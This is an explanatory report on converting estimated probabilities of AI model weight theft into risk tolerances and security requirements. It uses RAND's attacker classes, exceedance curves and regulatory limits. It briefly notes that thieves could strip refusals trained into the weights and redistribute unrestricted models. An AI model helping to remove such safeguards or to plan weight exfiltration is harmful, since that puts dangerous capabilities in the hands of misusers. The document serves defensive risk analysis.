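# Turning Modelled Probabilities of AI Model Weight Theft into Security Requirements and Risk Tolerances

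## What a modelled probability of weight theft says and leaves open

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine nearly everything it can do. Companies keep the weights of many of the most capable models secret. Analysts can estimate the chance that someone steals them anyway by using a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack and how. A developer or regulator then has to decide whether to demand stronger security, how much to spend on it, and whether to allow training or release, but the estimate alone is not enough to make any of these decisions.

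### What a thief gets

Weight theft means that an outsider or an insider obtains a usable copy of weights the developer meant to keep secret. Stealing a model is attractive because training one costs far more than running it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND at the time put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights themselves. A weight file gives its holder a working capability at once, whereas stolen research know-how is hard to use without chips, data and engineers (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026).

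Some of a developer's safeguards run on its own servers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently found and banned accounts using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. A developer could not ban a thief who runs a copy on private hardware. Other safeguards are refusals trained into the weights themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that whoever holds the weights could remove these refusals and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. People who could not have stolen the model themselves could then misuse it.

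The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the risks of stolen models to those of openly released ones, except that a stolen model may have none of the mitigations. Thieves also lack a company's reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution.

There are too few known cases to estimate the probability of such a theft from past frequency. According to the same report, there was no known confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, though RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. The public record probably understates the danger, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Any estimate of the probability of weight theft therefore relies heavily on expert judgement.

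### Classes of attacker and levels of protection

A single probability of "an attack" would not distinguish an amateur from a foreign intelligence service. RAND sorts attacking operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should thwart it. Each capacity includes everything the lower ones can do. The resources in the table are rough upper limits for one operation.

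| Operational capacity | People, time and budget | Starting position | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise; several days; $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | SL1: can likely thwart OC1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person; several weeks; $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most of OC2 |
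| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals; several months; $1 million. Or an insider with far less | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access | SL3: can likely thwart OC3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence; one year; $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: can likely thwart most of OC4 |
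| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; several years; $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of OC5 |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. A low-priority operation by a capable hacker group counts as OC2. According to RAND's definition, a leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. Those totals cover all of the state's targets. Estimating how many of the operations would target one AI developer is a separate and difficult task.

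The scale is also a simplification, as RAND acknowledges, because money, skill and inside access do not always rise together. OC3, for example, includes both a criminal syndicate with no inside access and a disgruntled researcher with inside access but no budget. RAND groups them because robust defence against either requires a comparable investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap.

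### From attempts to a probability

A model of weight theft needs two inputs for each class of attacker: the number of serious operations that class mounts against the developer in a year, and the attack-success probability, which is the chance that one such operation ends in theft. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this structure for a related problem, the harm from attackers who misuse AI. It separately estimates the number of attempts per actor per year, the chance of success for each tactic the attack requires, and the damage from each success, and combines them only at the end. Its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), shows that this separation lets an analyst tell whether risk rose because there were more attacks or because attacks succeeded more often.

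Attempts multiplied by success probability give a rate of thefts per year for each class, and the classes add up:

r = (attempts₁ × success₁) + (attempts₂ × success₂) + …

A rate is not yet a probability. To convert it, cut a period of t years into n short slices. The chance of a theft in any one slice is about rt/n, so the chance of getting through every slice without one is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, provided that the slices are independent of each other. As the slices get shorter this tends to exp(−rt). The chance of at least one theft is whatever remains:

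P(t) = 1 − exp(−rt)

Rearranging the formula gives the rate from a stated probability: r = −ln(1 − P)/t. This is useful when one source quotes a yearly figure and another quotes a figure for a model's whole life. When rt is small, it nearly equals the probability (a rate of 0.01 a year gives a probability of 0.995% in one year), so the two are easy to confuse. The gap between them widens as rt grows, because rt is the expected number of thefts, including repeat thefts of the same weights, while P is the probability of at least one theft.

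When the number of attempts n is known exactly and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is given by the simpler expression 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A defence that stops nine out of ten operations has a 65% chance of failing at least once against ten of them. RAND's feasibility ratings refer to a single operation, and RAND notes that many attempts raise the overall likelihood that one gets through.

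The following case and its figures are invented for illustration. A developer holds one secret model for two years. The calculation omits OC1 and OC2, on the assumption that existing security makes their contribution negligible.

| Attacker class (illustrative) | Attempts a year | Attack-success probability | Thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 4 | 1% | 0.04 |
| OC4 | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| OC5 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 |
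| All classes | 5.2 | | 0.24 |

The annual theft probability is 1 − exp(−0.24), or 21.3%. Over two years it is 1 − exp(−0.48), or 38.1%. Most of the attempts come from OC3, but the two state-level classes account for five-sixths of the risk. OC5 contributes as much risk as OC4 with a fifth of the attempts.

The two years are the exposure period, the time during which the weights exist, are secret and are worth stealing. It can begin well before release, because a nearly finished model is already worth stealing. RAND lists training, research and internal use among the settings in which weights need protection. The period ends if the developer publishes the weights, since guarding copies then has no value, and it may end sooner if an equally good model becomes freely available.

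The conversion's weakest assumption is that theft attempts succeed or fail independently. RAND describes how large groups invest in finding flaws in widely used software and then exploit the same flaw in several operations. Whether the developer's systems contain such a flaw would therefore tend to affect the outcome of many attempts at once. Suppose that, in the illustrative case, the rate is equally likely to be 0.44 thefts a year (with the flaw) or 0.04 (without it). The average rate is still 0.24, but the two-year probability of theft drops from 38.1% to 33.1% because the thefts are concentrated in the scenario with the flaw. That 33.1% is the average of a 58.5% risk with the flaw and a 7.7% risk without it, and the developer does not know which risk it faces. Attackers who learn from failed attempts also violate the independence assumption, and they can raise the true probability.

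The formula also assumes a constant rate. RAND warns that the feasibility of some attacks may change substantially over time, and two years is a long time in this field. This problem is easier to fix, because an analyst can estimate a separate rate for each year and replace rt with their sum.

### Probability, loss, tolerance and requirement

Even if everyone accepts the 38.1%, and most of the risk in the table of attackers comes from OC4 and OC5, RAND's report does not support the conclusion that the developer must reach SL5. RAND's security levels link protective measures to the attackers those measures would probably stop, but RAND writes that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required." Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend the same scheme to research know-how, describe it as a tool for working out what an organisation would need to do if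 it wants or is expected to protect something against a given class of adversary. They leave others to decide whether it should want to. RAND lists some factors in that decision, including how dangerous the model's capabilities are and whether people can get comparable ones elsewhere, and notes a live debate about whether some models need securing at all.

The levels also do not come with probabilities. Their definitions, which rest on expert consultation, depend on the words "likely", "most" and "could plausibly claim", so readers cannot derive a probability such as 10% or 1% from them.

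A theft model estimates only the probability of theft. It doesn't determine how much loss a theft would cause, how much risk is tolerable, or what security is required, though people often confuse these four things.

The loss from a theft depends on the model and the thief. In the illustrative case, if a theft happens, the chance that the first thief is an OC3 attacker is one in six, and the chance is five in twelve for each of OC4 and OC5. A criminal group might sell copies to anyone who pays, while a state might keep its copy and use it for espionage or to catch up with a rival. These are different harms to different people, and a single probability of theft does not distinguish between them. The probability would also be the same 38.1% for a model whose abilities anyone can already download as for one that could help a novice build a weapon.

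A risk tolerance is the limit on likelihood and severity against which the estimate is compared. Setting it means choosing how much risk to run, partly on behalf of people outside the company, so better intelligence about attackers will not determine it. Two directors could agree on every figure in the illustrative case and still disagree about whether the developer should go ahead.

A requirement states what the security has to achieve, for instance that the developer must reach SL4, or that an OC4 operation must succeed less than 1% of the time. Developers often set requirements without putting numbers on the other quantities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which a developer assigns security levels directly to capability thresholds. The developer sets level 2 for models that cross its first threshold for help with chemical, biological,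 radiological or nuclear weapons, reasoning that the low- and medium-resourced actors who would gain most are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at OC3 level. It recommends level 4 for its first threshold in automating AI research, but insists that the whole field must adopt this level. For cyberattack, it treats harm to innovation as a reason not to go above level 2. These choices involve judgements about probability and about how much risk is acceptable, but the developer expresses neither as a number that an outsider could check or dispute.

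Even a numerical tolerance does not determine a single security requirement, because a developer can lower the probability of theft in different ways and the calculation does not establish which is best. If the developer in the illustrative case cut the success probability of OC4 operations from 10% to 1%, a very large improvement, the two-year theft probability would fall from 38.1% to 25.9%. Keeping the model secret for one year instead of two, with no improvement in security, would lower it to 21.3%. The developer could do this by publishing the weights a year early, which would end the risk of theft by giving the model away, or by deleting them, which would lose a year of use.

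To get from a modelled probability to a decision, an analyst first estimates the theft rate, converts it to a probability over the exposure period and estimates the losses that theft would cause. Someone with the authority to do so then sets a risk tolerance. The analyst calculates the highest attack-success probability that the tolerance permits, and lowers it to allow for attackers who adapt and for errors in the estimate. Security staff translate this target into a security level and a set of controls, and check whether the controls are worth their cost. Only then can the developer or a regulator compare the security achieved with the security required and decide whether training, internal use or release may go ahead.

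## Loss exceedance curves and tolerance curves

The annual theft probability of 21.3% in the illustrative case covers thefts that do almost no harm as well as thefts that lead to a catastrophe. A tolerance limits both likelihood and severity, so an analyst first has to work out how likely losses of each size are. A loss exceedance curve shows the probability, on the vertical axis, that losses in a period, usually a year, will exceed each amount on the horizontal axis. The curve never rises from left to right, because every year with a loss above $10 billion is also a year with a loss above $1 billion.

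### Origins in insurance

The method comes from insurers who needed to know how much a natural disaster could cost them. Insurance Journal's *From Pin Maps to the World Wide Web* (2001) says Donald Friedman developed the first hurricane model for the insurer Travelers in the mid-1970s. He simulated only a small number of historical and hypothetical losses, too few to estimate how likely each size of loss was. In the 1980s Karen Clark developed a model with a large set of hypothetical events covering the range of what could happen. She first wrote about the idea in 1985 (Latchman, 2014), and a commercial version followed in 1987. Many insurers took little notice until 1992, when claims from Hurricane Andrew put 11 insurers out of business. Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022) calls the exceedance curve the most valuable output of a catastrophe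 model.

*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) has an example small enough to work by hand. It assumes at most one hurricane a year and gives each category a probability and a loss. Adding up the probabilities from the worst category downwards produces the curve, shown in the last column.

| Hurricane | Yearly probability | Loss | Yearly chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
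| Category 5 | 0.3% | 15 million | 0.3% |
| Category 4 | 0.6% | 8 million | 0.9% |
| Category 3 | 1.1% | 5 million | 2.0% |
| Category 2 | 3.0% | 3 million | 5.0% |
| Category 1 | 4.0% | 1 million | 9.0% |

Insurers often quote the reciprocal of the exceedance probability, which they call the return period. A 2% yearly chance of losing at least 5 million has a return period of 50 years. The chance is 2% in every year, including the next one, so the insurer can't count on 50 years without such a loss.

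Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen apply loss exceedance curves to cyberattacks in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*. Mullins's *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation* describes a version of their model. Experts on a system estimate the likelihood and cost of a set of events, and a simulation converts the estimates into two curves, one for inherent risk (before mitigation) and one for residual risk (after mitigation). The analyst compares both with a third curve for the organisation's risk tolerance. The estimates can also come from large data sets if the analyst filters the data for relevance to the organisation, according to *From Measurement to Management*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for information security and audit.

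Readers of these curves need to check whether the probabilities are yearly or assume that an attack has already happened. In an example from ISACA's *The elephant in the risk governance room*, a ransomware attack, if it occurs, has a 60% chance of causing losses above $20 million and a 20% chance of causing losses above $60 million. An organisation that expects such an attack once in ten years faces yearly chances of about 6% and 2%. Comparing the 60% and 20% figures with a yearly tolerance would overstate its risk tenfold.

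### Simulating the loss from weight theft

For the illustrative case, suppose that half of all thefts cost less than $1 billion and one in ten costs more than $20 billion, counting harm to everyone and not only to the developer. These figures are invented, like the rest of the case. Suppose also that the loss follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows the bell curve. Analysts often choose this distribution for losses because it excludes negative values and has a long tail of very large ones.

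The spread of the distribution, σ, is ln(20)/1.2816, or about 2.34, because the 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the middle. The simulation then has three steps:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is above 0.213, no theft occurs and the year's loss is zero.
2. If a theft does occur, draw a number z from a standard bell curve and set the loss to $1 billion × exp(2.34z). A z of 1 gives a loss of about $10 billion, and a z of 2 gives about $107 billion.
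3. Repeat this for many simulated years. For each amount on the horizontal axis, plot the share of years in which the loss was larger.

In 10,000 simulated years, about 2,130 would contain a theft. Losses would exceed $1 billion in about 1,070 of those years, $10 billion in about 350 and $100 billion in about 52. Another run could easily produce 40 or 64 for the last count, so an analyst interested in rare losses should simulate far more years.

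A case this simple has an exact answer. The yearly chance E(x) of losing more than x billion dollars is the annual theft probability P multiplied by the chance that a theft costs more than x:

E(x) = P × [1 − Φ(ln(x)/σ)]

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula gives yearly chances of 10.7%, 3.5% and 0.5% that losses exceed $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, respectively. Simulation becomes useful when several kinds of event can happen in the same year, because adding their separate curves together would give the wrong result. The analyst instead adds up the losses within each simulated year, then counts the years in which the total exceeds each threshold.

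This calculation allows for only one loss a year. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) starts from a more general model that insurers use, the compound Poisson process, in which a random number N of events occurs in a period, each with its own random loss Z, and the total loss is Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N. In the illustrative case, counting repeat thefts would raise the chance of exceeding $1 billion from 10.7% to a little over 11% if each one did new harm. However, a second stolen copy of the same weights might add much less harm than the first.

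### Comparing the curve with a tolerance

A tolerance curve uses the same axes, but its height is the highest probability the organisation will accept. Suppose the developer's directors accept at most a 5% chance a year of losing more than $1 billion, a 1% chance of losing more than $10 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing more than $100 billion. The risk is too high wherever the loss curve lies above the tolerance curve, as it does at all three points in the illustrative case.

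| Loss above (illustrative) | Chance if a theft occurs | Yearly chance | Tolerance | Highest annual theft probability that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | 10.7% | 5% | 10.0% |
| $10 billion | 16.2% | 3.5% | 1% | 6.2% |
| $100 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The last column is the tolerance divided by the chance that a theft costs more than the stated amount. To satisfy every point, the annual theft probability can be no higher than the lowest figure in that column, which is 4.1%, at the $100 billion point. The developer would therefore have to cut the probability to about a fifth of its present level. This would lower the whole loss curve by the same proportion, so the chance of losing more than $1 billion would fall to about 2%, well below the 5% limit.

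The 4.1% limit also depends on the loss distribution staying the same as security improves. If defences stopped criminals more often than states, states would commit a larger share of the remaining thefts, and these may do more or less harm than thefts by criminals. An analyst could account for this by giving each class of attacker its own loss distribution and drawing the attacker's class before drawing the loss.

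### What a single figure leaves out

A simpler summary is the expected yearly loss, the average over all simulated years. The mean of this lognormal distribution is exp(σ²/2), or about $15.4 billion per theft, so the expected yearly loss is 21.3% of that, about $3.3 billion. The mean is 15 times the median because a few losses are very large. Thefts that cost more than $100 billion make up 2.4% of thefts but contribute about 64% of the expected loss.

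A certain loss of $3.3 billion every year and a 0.33% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected loss of $3.3 billion a year. The first would break the directors' limit at $1 billion but satisfy the limits at $10 billion and $100 billion. The second would satisfy the limits at $1 billion and $10 billion but break the one at $100 billion. Expected loss is useful for comparing a control's benefit with its price, but it isn't enough to determine whether a risk is within a tolerance that sets different limits for large and small losses.

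Other summaries describe the tail more directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions two from finance, value at risk and conditional value at risk. Value at risk is the loss exceeded in a given share of years. In the illustrative case, the loss exceeded in the worst 1% of years is about $50 billion. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in those years, here about $245 billion. The paper found little research applying explicit risk measures to frontier AI and warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores.

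### Asking executives for a tolerance curve

An analyst usually has to work out a tolerance curve by questioning an organisation's leaders, which can take a single meeting. The analyst might ask whether they would accept a 10% yearly chance of losing more than $1 billion. If they refuse, the analyst lowers the probability until they agree, then repeats the process for a larger loss. After three or four points, the analyst connects them into a curve and asks the leaders to approve it. The organisation already accepts some risk, because it could always spend more on security, though a director may begin by insisting on none.

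Directors also need a way to judge what a given loss would mean. *A conversation about risk should start with a question about tolerance* (2021), by the insurance broker WTW, uses the example of a $100 million limit with a 2% probability. It suggests looking at how losses of different sizes would affect earnings per share, how shareholders would respond, and whether the company would breach its debt terms. It also relates the probability to the five years for which an average chief executive might hold the job. A 2% yearly chance comes to 9.6% over that period, which may feel less comfortable even though the risk is the same.

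However, an actuarial paper, *Elicitation and Elucidation of Risk Preferences*, calls this process "neither simple nor brief". Executives and professionals often mean different things by risk, so they have to agree on a meaning before they can state a preference. The paper also points to findings from behavioural finance and to survey techniques such as conjoint analysis, which infers what people value from their choices between alternatives.

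Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies have strong incentives to find their risk acceptable once they know what it is, and that setting limits in advance guards against this. On that argument, the directors should approve the tolerance curve before they see the loss curve.

This kind of questioning is harder for weight theft because the result depends on the rarest loss. Directors may have some feel for a 5% chance, but few could explain why they would accept a 0.1% chance of losing more than $100 billion and refuse a 0.2% chance. If they chose 0.2% in the illustrative case, the highest acceptable annual theft probability would rise from 4.1% to 6.2%, and the $10 billion point would set the limit instead. If they also added a point at $1 trillion, and accepted only a one in 100,000 yearly chance of losing more than that, the limit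 would fall to 0.6%.

### Harm to outsiders and harms without a price

WTW's questions about earnings and debt concern harm to the company. They leave out most of what people worry about with weight theft, which is harm to anyone a thief attacks using the stolen model, including people who have never dealt with the developer. The developer's own loss is also hard to measure, because the developer keeps its copy of the weights and loses only business and reputation.

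A tolerance for the company's losses is therefore a poor guide to acceptable losses for the public. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung set aside a company's financial, legal and reputational risks to concentrate on harm to society. Carpenter and colleagues add that governments will need to know the distribution of losses if the public ends up bearing them, whether through compensation or failures of critical infrastructure.

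Loss of life is the most obvious harm without an agreed price. Safety regulators can avoid pricing it by using an F/N diagram, which Koessler and colleagues describe as a graph with the number of fatalities N on the horizontal axis and their frequency F on the vertical axis. Each point on the curve usually gives the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Regulators that limit fatalities seem to set several pairs of likelihood and severity much more often than a single pair.

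These diagrams work like loss exceedance curves, with deaths in place of money. An accident that kills 10 people once in 100 years and one that kills 10,000 people once in 100,000 years both cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year, but they appear at different points on the diagram. A regulator who considers them equally bad can draw a limit line on which the permitted frequency falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. The line can be steeper if the regulator considers the larger accident worse. The vertical axis shows frequency rather than probability, which makes little difference for rare accidents.

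A developer could set one limit in dollars and another in deaths, and require a model to meet both. This would avoid putting a price on a life, but the analyst would need distributions of both deaths and financial losses from a theft. Some harms would fit neither graph. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that discrimination and harm to human rights are difficult to capture even with qualitative estimates. A shift in the balance of power between states, which might be the main consequence of a theft by an intelligence service, also has no natural unit.

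Another option is to define severity by an event, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon, without estimating the deaths or damage that would follow. Koessler and colleagues think the likelihood of such an event would usually be easier to estimate, but that a limit would be harder to choose, since whoever sets it still has to consider how much harm the event might cause.

### How much depends on the tail

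Insurers can check a hurricane model against many past storms, but for weight theft, experts would have to estimate both the typical loss and the extreme losses. Small disagreements about the extremes change the answer a great deal. The following table varies only the 90th percentile loss, with the median loss fixed at $1 billion and the directors' tolerances unchanged.

| 90th percentile of loss (illustrative) | Mean loss per theft | Highest acceptable annual theft probability | Point that sets it |
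|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5.0 billion | 10% | $1 billion and $10 billion |
| $20 billion | $15.4 billion | 4.1% | $100 billion |
| $40 billion | $63 billion | 1.8% | $100 billion |

Two experts could easily differ by a factor of four on the 90th percentile. Here that difference changes the mean loss by a factor of more than 12 and the acceptable theft probability by a factor of more than five.

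The tolerable theft probability also depends on the shape of the loss distribution. Losses above the median might instead follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding an amount falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in that amount. A power law can match the original median and 90th percentile exactly, but it allows an annual theft probability of only 2.4%. Its mean is infinite, so the expected yearly loss would have no finite value unless the analyst set a maximum possible loss, and the result would then depend largely on that maximum. An exceedance curve still gives an answer under a power law, although no available data could show whether 2.4% or 4.1% is the better one.

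Cyentia makes a similar point about security in general. Because the events are rare and often poorly documented, exceedance curves become less accurate as the return period gets longer. In the illustrative case, the tolerance that sets the limit is 0.1% a year, which corresponds to a return period of 1,000 years.

Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions by themselves. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to inform decisions, but rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. The 4.1% limit's sensitivity to the developer's assumptions supports this caution. The developer can still use the calculation to see which assumptions matter most. More precise estimates of ordinary thefts would barely change the limit, while evidence about whether a theft could cause more than $100 billion of harm would change it a lot.

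### Attempts to estimate the losses

No published loss distribution for weight theft appears to exist. The closest work covers people who misuse AI systems, regardless of how they got access. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses estimates from a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. It also experiments with using language models to simulate experts, because critics often say that quantitative risk assessment takes too much work to do at scale.

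One advantage of numerical estimates like these is that analysts can check them against actual events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damages. If yearly figures for actual harm show no such rise, analysts know to review the model. This check works for cybercrime, which does measurable damage every year, but it would work poorly for a loss estimated to occur once in several centuries.

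Carpenter and colleagues see a problem with estimating catastrophic losses that arises before analysts choose a distribution. Analysts have to know what could happen before they can estimate the loss from it, and with frontier AI they can't list all the possibilities. Carpenter and colleagues also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse than the worst past event can occur. An analyst who fitted a loss distribution for weight theft to records of ordinary data breaches would risk this mistake.

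The paper proposes building the distribution from invented scenarios, modelled on an exercise from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The programme gave insurers a detailed account of a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium-137, specifying the street corner, the explosive and the wind, and asked them to estimate their losses, although no such attack had ever happened. For AI, an agency would write a scenario and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would then combine the estimates, publish them and write another scenario. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to make a nerve agent and releases it in the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars.

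Repeating this process should gradually identify events that no one had imagined, so that someone can estimate them. The paper suggests that it can also correct excessive pessimism, because underwriters have to examine each step of a frightening scenario before they assign it a probability. It recommends that the people who write the scenarios be independent of those who assign the probabilities.

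They offer a procedure for producing a loss distribution, but it would be harder to apply to weight theft than to the Atlanta bomb. Insurers know where the buildings in Atlanta are, who works in them and roughly what repairs would cost. For a stolen model, underwriters would have to judge what harm the thief could do with it, how much of that harm would have happened anyway, and how soon an equally capable model would become freely available.

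## Risk appetite statements and numerical risk limits

The directors in the illustrative case expressed their tolerance as three numbers. A company is more likely to begin with a sentence such as "we have a very low appetite for weight theft". This sounds strict but sets no numerical limit, so developers with annual theft probabilities of 1% and 21.3% could both sign it in good faith.

### Appetite, tolerance and threshold

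COSO, a group of US accounting and auditing bodies, defines risk appetite as the types and amount of risk, "on a broad level", that an organisation will accept in pursuit of value. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear the risk that remains after its response. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives both definitions.

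A companion guide, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), compares the difference between risk appetite and risk tolerance to the difference between governance and management. It extends a diagram from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to show that senior leaders set the appetite, managers turn it into tolerances for their part of the organisation, and the staff who run each system work out what the tolerances require. A tolerance is always more specific than the appetite it is based on and has to stay within it.

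One example is a retailer whose leaders want to minimise disruption to its websites. Under the matching tolerance, regional managers may permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. In another, a university has no appetite for losing sensitive data but accepts the loss or theft of up to 10% of students' laptops, as long as students are not allowed to store sensitive data on them. Some of the examples are vague. An internet provider must apply security patches "within deadlines", but the tolerance includes no deadline.

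It also matters whether a number is a limit or a goal. FAIR Institute's *Setting Cyber Boundaries* converts "a low appetite for customer-impacting downtime" into a maximum of two hours of downtime a quarter, with a goal of more than 99.95% uptime. A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so the goal allows about 1.1 hours of downtime. A platform that was down for 1.5 hours would miss the goal but stay within the limit.

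ISO's general risk management standard, ISO 31000, uses the broader term "risk criteria" for whatever an organisation chooses in advance to judge whether a risk is acceptable. A limit on likelihood and severity is one such criterion. Koessler and colleagues mention others, such as whether a company uses the best available technology or whether the people at risk have consented. They call the limit a "risk threshold" and treat "risk limit" and "risk tolerance" as synonyms. They note that some writers on business risk call it "risk appetite", which loses the distinction between an appetite and a limit.

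A capability threshold, by contrast, concerns what a model can do. Security staff also set thresholds for indicators, which they can measure from day to day, such as the number of employees able to copy the weights. A developer can't measure its probability of theft this way. Quinn and colleagues advise organisations to re-evaluate a risk, and adjust controls if necessary, when an indicator goes outside its threshold.

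### Rewriting a vague statement

To make "a very low appetite for weight theft" testable, the directors first have to define what counts as theft. They might decide that a stolen encrypted file counts only once the thief also has the key. They also have to decide whether to include older versions of the model and copies held by a cloud provider.

Whether the developer meets a limit can depend on which attackers the limit covers. In the illustrative case, the tolerance curve allowed an annual theft probability of at most 4.1%. The probability of theft by an OC3 attacker alone is 3.9%, so the developer would meet the limit without any new security if the directors left out state attackers. The directors could instead set a separate limit for each class of attacker, but three limits of 4.1% would allow a combined probability of 11.8%. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million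 for debris, toxic release and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, a single limit of 100 in a million replaced them, which is about the same total.

A limit's strictness also depends on the period it covers. A limit of 4.1% a year allows 8.0% over the two-year exposure period, whereas a limit of 4.1% for the whole two years would allow only 2.1% a year. Harm may also come long after the theft. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit a company's yearly planning, but point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years. The directors could avoid this problem by applying the limit to thefts within the period and counting the resulting harm whenever it occurs.

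They also need to say how confident the developer must be in its estimate. Suppose again that there is a 50% chance that the developer's systems contain a software flaw that attackers can exploit repeatedly. The annual theft probability is 35.6% with the flaw and 3.9% without it. The average, 19.8%, is far above the limit, but there is a 50% chance that the true figure is below it, and a developer that wanted to pass could report only the 3.9%. If the directors require 90% confidence, the developer has to show that the chance of the flaw being present is at most 10%.

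A full statement for the illustrative case might then read:

> In any 12-month period, the probability that attackers of class OC3, OC4 or OC5, including insiders, obtain a usable copy of the model's weights must not exceed 4.1%. The developer must be at least 90% confident that it meets this limit. If it is not, the head of security must tell the board within five working days, and staff may make no new copies of the weights until a new estimate meets the limit.

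Even this statement is harder to test than the retailer's limit on outages. A developer with an annual theft probability of 21.3% would have no thefts in 79% of years, and a developer exactly at the limit would have none in 96%. A year without a theft is therefore weak evidence that a developer is within the limit, and a single theft would not prove that it had exceeded it. Some thefts may also go unnoticed. An outsider can instead check the estimate, its inputs and the reasons for them, so the developer would have to keep a record of how it reached the number.

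Quinn and colleagues describe several responses to a risk that exceeds its tolerance. Staff can add controls or transfer the risk, for instance by buying insurance. If that is not enough, they can ask their managers to reconsider, which might lead to stricter security requirements or a looser tolerance. If no one can treat the risk at a reasonable cost, the organisation has to avoid it, perhaps by redesigning the system. Insurance is a poor answer to weight theft because it would compensate the developer without protecting anyone the thief uses the model to attack. Loosening the tolerance is also a problem if the managers who can do it are the ones who want to use the model.

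### Limits in other industries

Regulators in older industries have set numerical limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected the examples below, taking the last two from a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues.

| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
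| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The US nuclear regulator uses safety goals to judge whether plants, including those already operating, need new requirements. The goals cover the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. When it developed the goals in the early 1980s, the regulator compared nuclear power with coal, the main competing way to generate electricity.

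These numbers cannot be applied to weight theft without their units. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year at the aviation limit has a 3 in a million chance of catastrophic failure each year, and a fleet of 10,000 such aircraft has a chance of about 3%. Model weights exist all 8,760 hours of the year, so one theft per billion hours would mean a yearly probability of about 1 in 114,000. To reach that, the developer in the illustrative case would have to cut its theft rate by a factor of about 27,000. There is no reason to think this is the right target. Flight-hours reflect both how long passengers are at risk and how much travel they get in return, but hours of storing weights are a poor measure of the number of attacks or the model's usefulness. A theft may also do little harm, while the aviation limit concerns an event that could kill everyone on board.

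The UK nuclear limit applies to an individual's risk of death per year. Many regulators use the same figure of 1 in a million a year for individual risk. For a power station, the people with the highest risk live nearby. Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may need to cover the whole world, because harm could occur anywhere. If a stolen model exposed all eight billion people to a risk of 1 in a million a year, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, even though each person's risk would be "broadly acceptable" by the UK standard.

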